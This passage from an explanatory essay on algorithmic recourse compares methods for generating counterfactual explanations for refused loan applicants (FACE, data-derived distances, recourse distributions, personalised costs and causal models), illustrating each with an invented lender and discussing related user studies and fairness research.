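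Freiesleben's criterion is more useful to a lender because it depends on whether people with the altered profile actually repay. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than they have. The lender cannot tell that loophole from real advice using distance or the model's score. It needs evidence about similar people, which the next three methods are meant to use.

### FACE: a path through real cases

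FACE stands for "feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations". Poyiadzi and colleagues look for a route from the applicant to an accepted person that passes through well-populated parts of the data:

1. Treat every person in the data as a point and join two points if they are no more than ε apart. Leave out any join that would require an impossible change, such as getting younger.
2. Give each join a length, which is the distance between the two people multiplied by −log of the data density halfway between them. Steps through empty regions therefore count as longer.
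3. Mark as targets all the people whose predicted chance of approval and whose surrounding density both exceed chosen thresholds.
4. Find the shortest path to any target with Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for route-finding.

Suppose one route covers a distance of 2.4 where the density is 0.01, and a detour covers 3.6 where it is 0.2. Weighted by the negative natural log of the density, their lengths are 2.4 × 4.61 ≈ 11.1 and 3.6 × 1.61 ≈ 5.8, so FACE selects the detour.

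The 2020 experiments were small. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset, with a prediction threshold of 0.75 and a density threshold of 0.001, FACE found no counterfactual at ε = 0.25, a good one at 0.5 and a bad one at 2, presumably because joins that long can cross empty regions. For two images of handwritten zeros, with 50 neighbours per point, each path passed through other zeros before reaching an eight.

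Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) list the drawbacks of FACE in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*. A small ε makes paths long and cuts off people in thinly populated regions, so members of under-represented groups may get no answer. FACE also needs the entire dataset, which raises privacy concerns. Their successor to FACE, LocalFACE, first moves from neighbour to neighbour towards an accepted profile, then builds a small graph along the way. It allows a long step if the data is dense all along it.

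### A distance taken from the data

Another remedy keeps the optimisation problem and changes the distance. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) start from the probability interpretation of the penalty form. Under that interpretation, squared L2 distance gives a bell curve that is centred on the applicant and does not depend on where other people are. The paper instead treats x and x′ as two correlated draws from the same population, modelled as a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.

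The result is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change δ as √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), so that changes against the usual pattern count as larger. Suppose the applicant's income is fixed, and that debt and late payments each have a standard deviation of one unit (£5,000 and one late payment) and a correlation of 0.8. Repaying £12,000 with late payments unchanged then has a distance of 4.0, compared with 2.4 if there were no correlation, because people with low debts tend to have few late payments. The nearest accepted profile has £7,700 less debt and 1.45 fewer late payments. With no correlation, it would have £8,800 less debt and 1.06 fewer late payments.

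Williams and colleagues also measure distance from a shifted point, αx + (1 − α)μ, which is the applicant at α = 1 and the average person at α = 0. Suppose the average customer earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has one late payment. At α = 0.5, the search starts from £35,000, £12,500 and 2.5 late payments, which already scores −0.3. To make a feature immutable, they set its correlation between x and x′ to 1.

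Their main experiment generated 3,000 counterfactuals per method on each of four datasets. To check plausibility, they computed the share of the five real people nearest to each counterfactual who had the favourable label. Each cell below gives the average squared L2 distance, then that share. The paper labels the distances L2, but some are smaller than the largest change to a single feature, so they must be squared.

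| Dataset | Penalty method, L2 | Penalty method, new distance | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.009; 5.8% | 0.018; 11.5% | 2.201; 61.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.006; 28.9% | 0.010; 34.1% | 0.625; 99.3% |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 0.069; 11.2% | 0.078; 18.6% | 1.054; 72.9% |

The new distance raised the share for all four methods the researchers tested it with, on all four datasets. The gains for the penalty method were modest, and on Adult nearly nine in ten neighbours still had the unfavourable label. This may be partly because the researchers tuned each method to minimise L2 distance. The new distance can also add unnecessary changes. On HELOC, it raised the number of features that the penalty method changed needlessly from 1.8 to 6.9.

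### A distribution of answers

The most recent of the three remedies gives up the single nearest profile. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, build a probability distribution over profiles for each refused person and draw samples from it. They first learn a distribution p⁺ from people whose real outcome was favourable, and then "tilt" it towards the applicant:

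new probability ∝ p⁺(x′) × exp(−a‖δ‖₁ − b‖δ‖₀)

The weight a sets how strongly the tilt favours small changes, and b sets how strongly it favours changing few features. Suppose the profile with £12,000 less debt has a probability of 0.001 under p⁺, and a profile with one unit of change in each of the three features has 0.01. Their L1 distances are 2.4 and 3. With a = 1 and b = 0, the three-feature profile is 5.5 times as likely as the debt-only one. With a = b = 1, the debt-only profile is 1.3 times as likely as the three-feature one.

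Most models of data don't allow the tilted distribution to be computed exactly, so Sabu and colleagues use a probabilistic circuit, which builds a complicated distribution by multiplying and averaging one-feature distributions. The exponent is a sum over features, so its exponential is a product of one-feature factors. The method can therefore reweight each one-feature distribution separately and then update the averages, without retraining.

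The method applies actionability limits directly by fixing immutable features and excluding changes in forbidden directions. It then draws up to 10,000 samples, discards those that the classifier rejects or that break known causal rules, and groups the rest. The person receives one typical profile from each group.

The main experiment used three lending and income datasets. The rivals were DiCE, an integer programme called LiCE that rewards likely profiles, and MIO, which is LiCE without that reward. These are the results on Adult:

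| Method | People given a usable answer | Distinct sets of changed features per person | Average negative log-likelihood (lower is more plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 59.8% | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| LiCE | 89.1% | 1.0 | 12.1 |
| MIO | 97.0% | 2.5 | 19.4 |
| Tractable recourse distributions | 100% | 2.5 | 14.2 |

The new method also found a counterfactual for everyone on German Credit and Give Me Some Credit. The checks passed 18.5% of its samples on Adult, 18.1% on German Credit and 71.1% on Give Me Some Credit. Sabu and colleagues write that it had the best average plausibility on all three datasets, but LiCE did better on Adult in their own results. They also score plausibility with the same p⁺ that their method samples from, which favours their method.

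*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) likewise looks for many answers, because minimising distance can lead into an "adversarial trap". Tabei's method uses a language model to propose changes, rejects those that break the actionability limits, and tests the rest on the decision model. With 30 calls to the language model, it found more valid counterfactuals than DiCE on four datasets, but DiCE changed fewer features.

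### Nearest answers against supported ones

These methods give up some closeness for plausibility. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) argue in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* that this is worthwhile because the model that refused someone is seldom the only good one. Predictive multiplicity means that several models fit the same data about equally well but disagree about individuals.

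Suppose the lender has a second, equally accurate model that scores applicants as 0.3 + 0.03 × income − 0.08 × debt − 0.35 × late payments. The nearest counterfactual, with a debt of £3,000, scores exactly 0 under the original model but −0.44 under this one. A real customer with an income of £40,000, a debt of £8,000 and one late payment passes both, scoring 0.8 and 0.51. This customer is 5.4 units from the applicant in L1 distance, compared with 2.4 for the nearest counterfactual.

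Pawelczyk and colleagues call the nearest accepted profile a "sparse" counterfactual, and the nearest accepted profile with a non-zero probability in the population a "data support" counterfactual. The data support counterfactual can never be closer than the sparse one, because it is chosen from a subset of the accepted profiles. They also show that it is at most twice as far away if the model of the data is perfect.

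The triangle inequality alone does not prove this limit. Because the applicant is a real case, the real case closest to the sparse counterfactual is at most twice as far from the applicant as the sparse counterfactual is. But the lender may not accept that case. Suppose everyone in the data had four late payments, and each £1,000 of income above the applicant's came with £400 of extra debt. The income would add 0.04 points and the debt would remove 0.04, so everyone would score −1.2. No supported counterfactual would exist, although the sparse one would still be only 2.4 units away.

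Another result sets an upper limit on the average distance a refused person must move to be accepted by two models at once. The limit depends on how much the models' scores differ for refused people and on their errors among those people, so two models with the same overall accuracy can still require very different changes.

The 2020 experiment tested how often advice based on one model also worked under others. It used two datasets, HELOC, with 8,291 people and 23 features, and Give Me Some Credit, with 10 features. The alternatives were linear models and random forests with error rates within about five percentage points of the original's. Two methods, Growing Spheres and the integer programme of Ustun and colleagues, looked for near profiles. The third, C-CHVAE, searched a compressed representation of the data for supported profiles. C-CHVAE's advice carried over most often in nearly every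 comparison, except when advice based on a random forest was tested on linear models on HELOC. Even so, when advice based on linear models was tested on random forests on HELOC, only roughly 4% to 14% of any method's advice worked.

The supported advice also required larger moves in the population ranking on both datasets. A possible explanation comes from the credit data, where most people whom the model rightly approved had paid on time. C-CHVAE's profiles reflected this, while the integer programme often left late payments unchanged, so its advice was closer to the applicants but less like the profiles of people with good records.

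The usual reply is that sparse answers are easier to understand and follow. Wachter and colleagues recommended L1 partly because they considered sparse answers easier to understand, but they did not test this on people, and Karimi and colleagues note that not everyone accepts it.

The survey by Williams and colleagues is some evidence against the reply. Participants saw hypothetical decisions, chose the more "satisfying" of two explanations, and gave reasons. In 430 comparisons on German Credit, they cited more detail 28 times and fewer changes only twice. In 573 comparisons on Adult, the counts were at least 40 and 8. On a third dataset, about lung cancer, participants preferred DiCE, which favours small changes, to FACE. The survey found no overall winner, and it did not measure whether people understood the explanations or could have acted on them.

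The experiment of Pawelczyk and colleagues does not settle the matter either, because their "sparse" methods minimise distance rather than the number of changes. Growing Spheres, for example, changed 14 features on average in the Adult test described earlier. Their evidence is against answers close to the boundary, but an answer can change only one or two features and still lie well inside the accepted region. They also limit their argument to advice. Someone contesting a refusal needs to know how the model that refused them behaves, and the nearest counterfactual shows this even if another model would classify that profile differently.

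For advice, the supported counterfactual is easier to justify if the lender might use a different model next time. It may require a long change, but Small and colleagues suggest splitting such a change into steps that each alter only a few features, which makes the length less of a problem.

### What the restrictions cost

Restricting X never shortens the distance to the nearest accepted profile. As the applicant's case shows, the distance can stay the same or increase, or X may no longer contain any accepted profile. The middle rows of the table add one limit at a time, and the limit in the last row applies without the others.

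| Restriction on x′ | Nearest accepted change | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Debt −£12,000 | 2.4 |
| Late payments stay at 4 | Debt −£12,000 | 2.4 |
| Also, debt falls by at most £5,000 | Debt −£5,000, income +£17,500 | 2.75 |
| Also, income rises by at most £10,000 | None (best score −0.3) | – |
| Must be the real customer described above | Income +£10,000, debt −£7,000, three fewer late payments | 5.4 |

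Here the plausibility restriction increases the distance far more than any actionability limit that still leaves an answer. The Williams benchmark shows a similar effect. Taking square roots of the averages, FACE's counterfactuals were about 4 times as far away as the penalty method's on HELOC and 16 times as far on Adult. Actionability limits can also add a lot of distance. In the MACE experiment, fixing age doubled the average L1 distance for those affected. The two kinds of restriction can also conflict. The real customer has only one late payment, so an applicant who cannot reduce their number of late payments cannot reach that profile.

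When a search returns nothing, the reason depends on the method. The integer programme of Ustun and colleagues can prove that no allowed profile would be accepted. FACE may find nothing because ε is too small or because the data contains few people like the applicant. In a sampling method, 10,000 failed draws may only mean that acceptable profiles are rare. Applicants should be told which of these happened, because a proof means that no change within the stated limits would get them approved, while a gap in the data may only mean that the lender has seen too few people like them.

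## The assumption that distance measures effort

Lenders who offer the nearest accepted profile as advice rely on an argument that they seldom write out:

1. The best advice is the accepted profile that takes the person the least effort to reach.
2. Effort grows with the size of the change to each feature.
3. One exchange rate between features, the same for every applicant, turns those changes into a single total.
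4. So the best advice is the nearest accepted profile.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It concerns only advice, and not explanations meant for contesting a refusal.

The fullest criticism comes from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They find four assumptions behind both counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. The second is that different features can be put on one scale using only the training data. The third is that a lender can explain its decision without regard to the rest of the person's life. The fourth is that the lender's model is stable, always responds to a feature in the same direction, and only ever answers yes or no.

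### Effort and the size of a change

Suppose the lender counts late payments from the last three years. If the invented applicant's four late payments all date from a spring almost three years ago, they will drop off the file within weeks, and a clean record takes no effort. If they date from last spring, they will stay on the file for about two years whatever the applicant does. The L1 distance is 4 units in both cases, because the formula includes the number of late payments but not their dates. The distance for repaying £12,000 is 2.4 units.

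Barocas and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone could qualify for credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying six months longer in their job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, it makes more sense to wait. If the person needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, advice to earn more is better.

Distance is also symmetric. Borrowing another £5,000 and repaying £5,000 both count as a distance of one unit, although the applicant could do the first in an afternoon and would need 20 months for the second at £250 a month. The symmetry does no harm here because this lender's rule never rewards more debt. It would do harm if the model preferred people with two to four years in their job to those with five or more, a pattern that Barocas and colleagues consider possible. For someone with six years, the nearest accepted profile would have four,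 which they could never reach by staying.

Effort can also rise in jumps. If the applicant's next promotion pays £8,000 more, a counterfactual that requires an extra £2,000 takes as much work as one that requires an extra £8,000. A single action can change several features, and L1 distance counts each change separately. A new job raises income but resets the length of employment, whereas waiting for a raise improves both, so a smaller raise might be enough to change the decision. The next section covers these side effects.

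### One exchange rate for everyone

Scaling by the spread of the data, whether with the MAD or with percentiles, makes the exchange rate between features depend on a lender's other customers. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data makes $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and a competitor whose data makes it $10,000. Two lenders with the same scoring rule could therefore give the invented applicant different advice, since a change in other customers' incomes is enough to switch the advice from debt to income.

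The spread of a feature's values is not even a rough guide to how easily a person can change it. Customers' ages vary widely, for example, but nobody can change their age. A search that divides by spread counts changes to widely varying features as easier, although the variation may only show that people differ.

Barocas and colleagues suggest measuring the money, effort or time a change takes instead. But these can differ between two applicants with identical files. Suppose one has £12,000 in savings that the file doesn't record, and the other can spare £250 a month and would need four years to save that much. The distance depends only on x and x′, so every search gives both applicants the same answer, whatever norm and units it uses. The lender needs information that isn't in x to tell them apart.

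To choose a helpful explanation, a lender would have to know about the borrower's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because explanations are meant to give people back some control, but collecting this information could reduce that control. Borrowers might, for example, manage their friendships with their credit in mind. People can give a lawyer private information without losing control of their affairs because the lawyer has a legal duty to act in their interest. A lender has no such duty, and Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring one for whoever issues the explanation. They also want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and researchers to collect long-term records of what refused people did that later got them approved.

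### When the easiest route is not the best one

Even a perfect measure of effort would not settle which advice is best, because the changes also affect the rest of the applicant's life. A higher income would help with far more than this loan, so it could be worth more effort than repaying debt. A change that helps with the loan can also do harm elsewhere. Barocas and colleagues describe someone considering a new job for its health insurance, who would be foolish to stay put just because a refusal notice mentioned length of employment.

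Loans also come with an interest rate. The nearest accepted profile lies on the decision boundary, so a lender that prices by risk would probably offer its worst terms to an applicant with that profile. This counterfactual is no use to a careful borrower who would only accept a low rate. The lender has to pick a target rate before it can search for a counterfactual, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it could pick the most profitable rate.

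Advice to aim for an exact value also assumes that partial progress helps and that overshooting does no harm. These assumptions may not hold if the model's score rises and then falls as a feature increases. People also need the model to stay the same while they work towards the target; a later section covers this.

### What people choose in experiments

Researchers still build the assumption into their evaluations. *RecourseBench* (2026), for example, favours advice that changes few features on the grounds that it is "cognitively and operationally simpler". Few studies have tested the assumption on people.

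*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) reports a study of 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no existing loans. Each imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income, filled in a profile of 16 items, and waited two weeks for a review. All were refused, because a hidden rule limited loans to a quarter of income. Each participant then saw five profiles of real people who would have passed: one with the fewest differences from their own, one with the smallest L1 distance (scaled by range), and three chosen at random. On seven-point scales, they rated whether each profile was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would make the changes.

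After the researchers removed 72 ratings of plans that participants considered impossible, 1,738 remained. How reasonable people found the explanation was unrelated to either L0 (p = 1.00) or L1 (p = 0.35). Their willingness to act was highest at the smallest distances, then fell as distance grew and levelled off. Distance therefore helped to distinguish very small changes from large ones but was no help in comparing large changes with each other. Tominaga and colleagues recommend setting a firm upper limit on distance.

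The result on explanations is weaker than it looks. The hidden rule depended only on income, and the researchers left income out of the profiles so that the advice would vary. One participant, whose plan was to telework two to four hours a day instead of up to two, commented "Almost same" and gave it the lowest rating. Another, told to go from a junior college education to a university degree, asked "That's it?" Neither change would have affected the decision, so both were right to be sceptical. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people judge true explanations. The willingness ratings also measure only intentions, and nobody had really applied for the loan.

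Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, began with a pilot in which 20 online workers each compared 20 pairs of plans for a refused loan. In every pair, one plan had the smaller ordinary L1 distance, and the other was nearer under weights the researchers had chosen to reflect difficulty. Participants picked the plan with the smaller L1 distance in about 64% of cases. In the comparisons on sparsity, they picked the plan with fewer changes in about 70%. Choudhury and colleagues read this as a failure of the standard measures, but ordinary L1 distance predicted people's choices better than chance (50%) and better than the researchers' weights did.

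Closeness seems to help people learn how a model works. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had 100 online players feed plants to aliens and try to work out which combinations made the herd grow. After every two rounds, half of the players saw the nearest better choices, and the other half saw better choices restricted to examples in the model's training data. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, players who saw the nearest choices did better, though the two groups reported no difference in how useful they found the feedback. Players could switch plants without effort, so the experiment does not show that nearest counterfactuals are easy to act on.

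### Advice that misses a circumstance

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested what happens when something outside the model affects which route is best. Participants played career counsellors to students who had been refused an internship, and chose up to four courses for each student over three semesters. The students risked eviction, so they needed to reapply quickly, but neither the model nor the explanations took account of the timetable. Every participant did some tasks with the nearest accepted CV and others with a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to an American refusal notice.

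In some tasks the counterfactual's courses fitted into two semesters. In others they took three, although a different set of courses would have taken only two. A later experiment gave participants two counterfactuals instead of one. The table gives the average number of semesters before a successful application, where 2 is the best possible result and 3 the worst.

| What participants saw | Counterfactual advice | Ranked list |
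|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual, which fits the timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| One counterfactual, which does not fit | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Two counterfactuals, both fit | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Two counterfactuals, one fits | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Two counterfactuals, neither fits | 2.95 | 2.36 |

About as many applications succeeded with a single counterfactual (78.5%) as with the list (77.2%). The counterfactual led to longer delays, though, because most people followed it closely even when doing so was slow. Yet 74% preferred the counterfactual, mostly because it was specific, while one participant who preferred the list said it "feels more like advice". Asking people which explanation they like would therefore have favoured the one that did worse when the timetable mattered. A chart showing how much each skill counted did not improve on the list either.

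The researchers designed the awkward timetables to make the counterfactuals fail, so the experiment does not show how often they fail in practice. The participants were also advising fictional students. But the experiment does show that a precise target can discourage people from looking for a better option, even when they have information that the model lacks.

### Learning one person's costs

One reply keeps the optimisation problem and replaces the common exchange rate with personal weights. Choudhury and colleagues tested a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju had previously tried only in simulation. A person compares pairs of plans, and a statistical model called Bradley–Terry works out which features they would rather change. It gives each feature a strength β, and the chance that the person prefers changing feature i to changing feature j is

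e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The weight on feature i in the distance is then −βᵢ, so features that the person avoids count for more.

Suppose the invented applicant would rather raise income than repay debt three times out of four. The strength for income is then ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than for debt, and the weight on debt is 1.1 higher than the weight on income. The comparisons determine only this difference, but the L1 answer depends on the ratio of the weights. With weights of 1 for income and 2.1 for debt, the nearest counterfactual is to earn £30,000 more. With weights of 10 and 11.1, it is again to repay £12,000. The method therefore also needs a rule for setting the overall level of the weights, and the choice of rule can change the advice.

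In the main study, 41 people in the United States completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between plans in 25 invented loan refusals, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each person's weights. In the second, they chose from 15 new pairs of plans on which their personal weights and the ordinary L1 distance disagreed. They picked the plan favoured by their own weights 80.2% of the time, and 31 of the 41 did so in at least 70% of their choices. This is better evidence for personal weights than the pilot was against distance, because the researchers estimated the weights from one set of choices and tested them on another. But many participants came from university mailing lists or through personal contacts, and the model had only five features.

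Interviewers also increased the size of a change step by step until people rejected it, and everyone had limits. One participant said that a rise in income of more than 20% would mean changing jobs. A 20% limit would be £6,000 for the applicant, which would rule out the L2 answer (£9,600 more income), the L∞ answer (£10,000 more) and earning £30,000 more. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a lender can ask people for their limits instead of estimating them, and add them to the search as constraints.

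They then combined the two findings in a model in which people discard any plan that exceeds a personal limit, then choose the remaining plan with the smallest weighted distance. The model predicted 84.4% of choices, but only 32 of 369 scenarios left two acceptable plans to choose between, and the researchers had built the model from the same data.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a method that asks people about their preferences during the search. In simulations, it needed only a handful of questions to find plans that took less effort than those found by methods that ignore personal differences in effort. According to the paper, nobody had yet tried such a method on people who felt unfairly treated by a real decision.

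### Allowing for many possible costs

Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, generate many plausible cost functions instead of asking users for theirs. They then look for a small set of accepted profiles that contains at least one easy option under most of these functions. Each function gives the cost of changing a feature from one value to another, on a scale from 0 (no effort) to 1 (as hard as possible), or infinity if the change is impossible. Repaying a debt can therefore be harder than borrowing, whereas a distance is the same in both directions.

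For a set of options S and M sampled cost functions, the method minimises the expected minimum cost:

(1/M) Σᵢ min over x′ in S of costᵢ(x, x′)

The minimum is there because a person only needs one option they can use. Suppose the applicant is equally likely to be one of three kinds of person, with these costs:

| Option | Has savings | Can change jobs | Late payments about to expire |
|---|---|---|---|
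| Repay £12,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Earn £30,000 more | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Four fewer late payments | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the lender can offer two options, the expected minimum cost of offering debt repayment and waiting for the late payments to expire is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.4. The expected minimum cost is 0.5 for repaying debt and earning more, and 0.47 for earning more and waiting. The lender should therefore offer the first pair, even though it includes waiting, which means four fewer late payments and is the furthest of the three options in L1 distance.

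To sample a cost function, Yadav and colleagues randomly choose which features a person would change and how willing that person is to change each one. They then mix two measures of difficulty, the shift in percentiles and the number of steps (such as from school to a bachelor's degree to a master's). On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the share of simulated people who got an option below a chosen cost was up to 25.9 percentage points higher than with the best rival method. The method still performed well when the simulated people's costs followed a different distribution from the sampled ones. In a small human check, three student annotators judged 100 cases and preferred the new method's options 57% of the time, against 25% for the integer programme of Ustun and colleagues.

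The result depends on whether the sampled costs cover the person in question. If none of the samples represents someone with childcare duties and no savings, the set may contain nothing suitable for them.

### Offering several different answers

A lender can also offer varied options and let the applicant choose, without modelling costs at all. Russell's repeated search, described earlier, is one way to find them. DiCE instead searches for k counterfactuals at once and subtracts a reward for diversity from the total it minimises. To calculate the reward, it builds a k × k table K whose entries are

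Kᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j)

and takes the table's determinant. With two counterfactuals, this is 1 − K₁₂². If one tells the applicant to repay £12,000 and the other £12,500, they are 0.1 units apart in L1 distance, and the reward is 1 − 0.91² ≈ 0.17. If the other tells them to earn £30,000 more, the two are 5.4 units apart and the reward is about 0.98.

The reward depends on how different the profiles are, not on how hard they are to reach. Repaying £12,000, earning £30,000 more and having four fewer late payments make a very diverse set, but someone without savings, prospects of a better job or old late payments could make none of these changes. Yadav and colleagues object to diversity for this reason, and the experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues is consistent with their objection. Two counterfactuals raised the success rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for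 the ranked list, and were faster than the list when one fitted the timetable. When neither did, they were slower than the list by more than half a semester.

More options would make a miss less likely, but Barocas and colleagues point out that they also reveal more of the model. An applicant could easily reconstruct the invented lender's rule, because its boundary is a flat plane in three dimensions and the three one-feature counterfactuals give three points on it, enough to fix the plane. The applicant could then work out whether the lender would accept any given file. Real models would take many more counterfactuals to reconstruct, but lenders worried about trade secrets or about people gaming the score have a reason to keep the list short. The same worry applies to interactive tools that let people try out changes.

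### Comparing the burden on different groups

Researchers also use distance to assess whether one group of refused applicants, such as women, has to do more than another to get approved. The November 2026 study by Cavus and Yardimci tested whether making a model's decisions fairer makes recourse fairer. They measured the burden on the less privileged group as its average Gower distance minus the other group's, or zero if the difference was negative.

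Making decisions fairer did not reliably narrow the gap in distance between groups. On the FICO data, giving some people more weight in training removed a gap between groups in how often a linear model approved those who deserved it. Averaged across all five datasets, however, it raised the gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Cavus and Yardimci suspect that it moves the decision boundary into regions with few people from the less privileged group, though they did not measure this. Another remedy, which duplicates or drops the records of people close to the boundary, brought decisions and recourse into better agreement.

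These gaps are small. With 20 features, an average Gower distance of 0.0121 is about a quarter of the distance added by changing one category. Replacing negative gaps with zero also inflates the averages, since gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 in two datasets would average 0.005 instead of 0. In the German Credit data, the less privileged group included only 14 refused people.

Even with better statistics, equal distances would not mean equal burdens. Suppose refused applicants in two groups all need to repay £12,000, but people in one group can typically spare £500 a month and people in the other £250. The distances are equal, but one group needs two years and the other four. If the group with less to spare also faces the longer distance, the comparison understates its disadvantage. An auditor with data on spare income could convert the debts into months of repayment before comparing the groups,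 but this would still leave out features such as late payments, which money cannot remove.

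## The assumption that features can be changed independently

Converting debts into months of repayment still assumes that nothing else on the file changes while the applicant repays. The formula x′ = x + δ makes the same assumption about every feature, so reducing the debt by £12,000 leaves income and late payments unchanged. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, call this the independently manipulable features assumption.

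Suppose the invented applicant pays late because the monthly instalments are too high, and the lender counts only the past year's late payments. Suppose also that each £3,000 of debt repaid prevents one late payment over the following year. If the applicant repays £6,000 and reapplies a year later, they have a debt of £9,000 and two late payments. The score is 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 0, and the lender approves the application. The solution to the standard problem was to repay £12,000.

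The search does not select this profile because its L1 distance is 3.2 units (1.2 for the debt plus 2 for the late payments), compared with 2.4 for repaying £12,000. But the two late payments disappear without any effort beyond the repayment.

Side effects can also work against the applicant. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income brings £200 of new debt, because people who earn more rent bigger flats and buy cars on credit. The lender has said an income of £60,000 would have been enough. The applicant doubles their income to £60,000, but their debt grows to £21,000 and the score is 0.3 + 2.4 − 2.1 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the lender refuses again. The applicant would have needed £60,000 more income, not £30,000. If each extra £1,000 of income brought £400 of debt, no increase in income would be enough.

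Plečko and colleagues give a formula for a similar case. A lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by 1 unit, and an applicant is 0.5 short. If spending rises by α for each unit of extra income, the applicant needs a raise of 0.5 ÷ (1 − α). At α = 0.5 this is twice the standard answer, which holds spending fixed, and no raise is enough once α reaches 1.

### Structural causal models

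To predict side effects, we need to know which features affect which, and how. A structural causal model, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has one equation for each feature. The equation computes the feature from its direct causes and a hidden factor, which stands for everything relevant that the data doesn't record. For the applicant who pays late because of debt, with money in £1,000s, the model could be

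income = U₁

debt = U₂

late payments = debt ÷ 3 + U₃

Each equation works in one direction. Cutting the debt reduces late payments, but avoiding late payments by setting up automatic transfers leaves the debt unchanged. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, so here it has a single arrow from debt to late payments.

Computing what would happen to this applicant if they cut their debt to £9,000 takes three steps:

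1. **Infer the hidden factors.** Income and debt give U₁ = 30 and U₂ = 15. A debt of £15,000 predicts five late payments and the applicant has four, so U₃ = −1.
2. **Impose the action.** Replace the equation for debt with "debt = 9" and keep the others.
3. **Recompute what follows.** Late payments are now 9 ÷ 3 − 1 = 2.

The inferred factors make the answer specific to this applicant, who is a little more punctual than is typical for their debt. A typical customer with the same income and a debt of £9,000 would have three late payments and score −0.3.

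Replacing an equation assumes that the action overrides the feature's usual causes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that many actions only add to those causes. Someone who borrows from family to raise their bank balance can go on saving part of their salary, and a dose of insulin doesn't stop the body from regulating its own insulin. In such cases the equation stays, and the action adds a fixed amount to its result.

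### Searching over actions

Karimi and colleagues use these models to restate the optimisation problem:

minimise cost(A) over all feasible actions A, subject to f(x_A) ≥ 0

Here x_A is the profile that results when the person with data x carries out action A, computed by the three steps above. The lender's rule is unchanged, but the search now runs over actions instead of profiles, and the cost covers only what the person does. Beretta compares the standard problem to a mountaineer choosing the nearest refuge in a straight line, and the causal one to a mountaineer using a map to find the refuge that is quickest to reach, which may be a different one.

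If the score and the causal equations are all linear, and each action adds a fixed amount to a feature, the new problem is no harder than the old one. The effects of several actions add up, so we can replace each feature's weight in the score with its total effect. For the applicant, repaying one unit of debt (£5,000) adds 0.5 points directly and another 0.5 by preventing 1⅔ late payments. The minimum L1 cost is therefore 1.2 ÷ 1.0 = 1.2 units, or £6,000. With other models the search can be much harder, because we also have to choose which combination of features to act on.

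Karimi and colleagues also prove that a person who follows the standard advice, changing only the features that differ between x and x′ and by exactly the stated amounts, will in general arrive at x′ if and only if those features affect no others. Features that don't depend on the changed ones keep their values. A feature that does depend on them will also change, producing a different profile from x′, unless its equation is flat over the relevant range.

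Karimi and colleagues conclude that the advice guarantees approval under the same condition. But an applicant can get the loan without reaching x′. If debt affects late payments, repaying £12,000 leads to a debt of £3,000 and no late payments, which scores 1.2. This advice works but costs twice as much as necessary. When income brings new debt, the advice fails.

The person could also reach x′ by keeping the other features fixed, for example by refusing all new credit as their income grows. This takes effort too, but a distance function adds nothing for features that don't change.

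A further proposition is that the minimum-cost action never has a higher cost than a working action taken from the nearest counterfactual. This follows from the definition of a minimum, since the causal search also considers that action. The difference in cost depends on the case.

### How much the causal version saved

In an invented example by Karimi and colleagues, a person earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank, and gets a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactual has $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is just enough to get the loan. When each change is divided by the feature's range, the raise is about half as large as the extra savings.

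They then used four features from the German Credit data: gender, age, loan size and loan duration. Bigger loans tend to run longer, and applicants could not choose the duration directly. For a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to wait until he was 38. The causal search produced the advice to reapply after a year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. This required 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the standard advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice under a logistic regression and 65% more under a decision tree.

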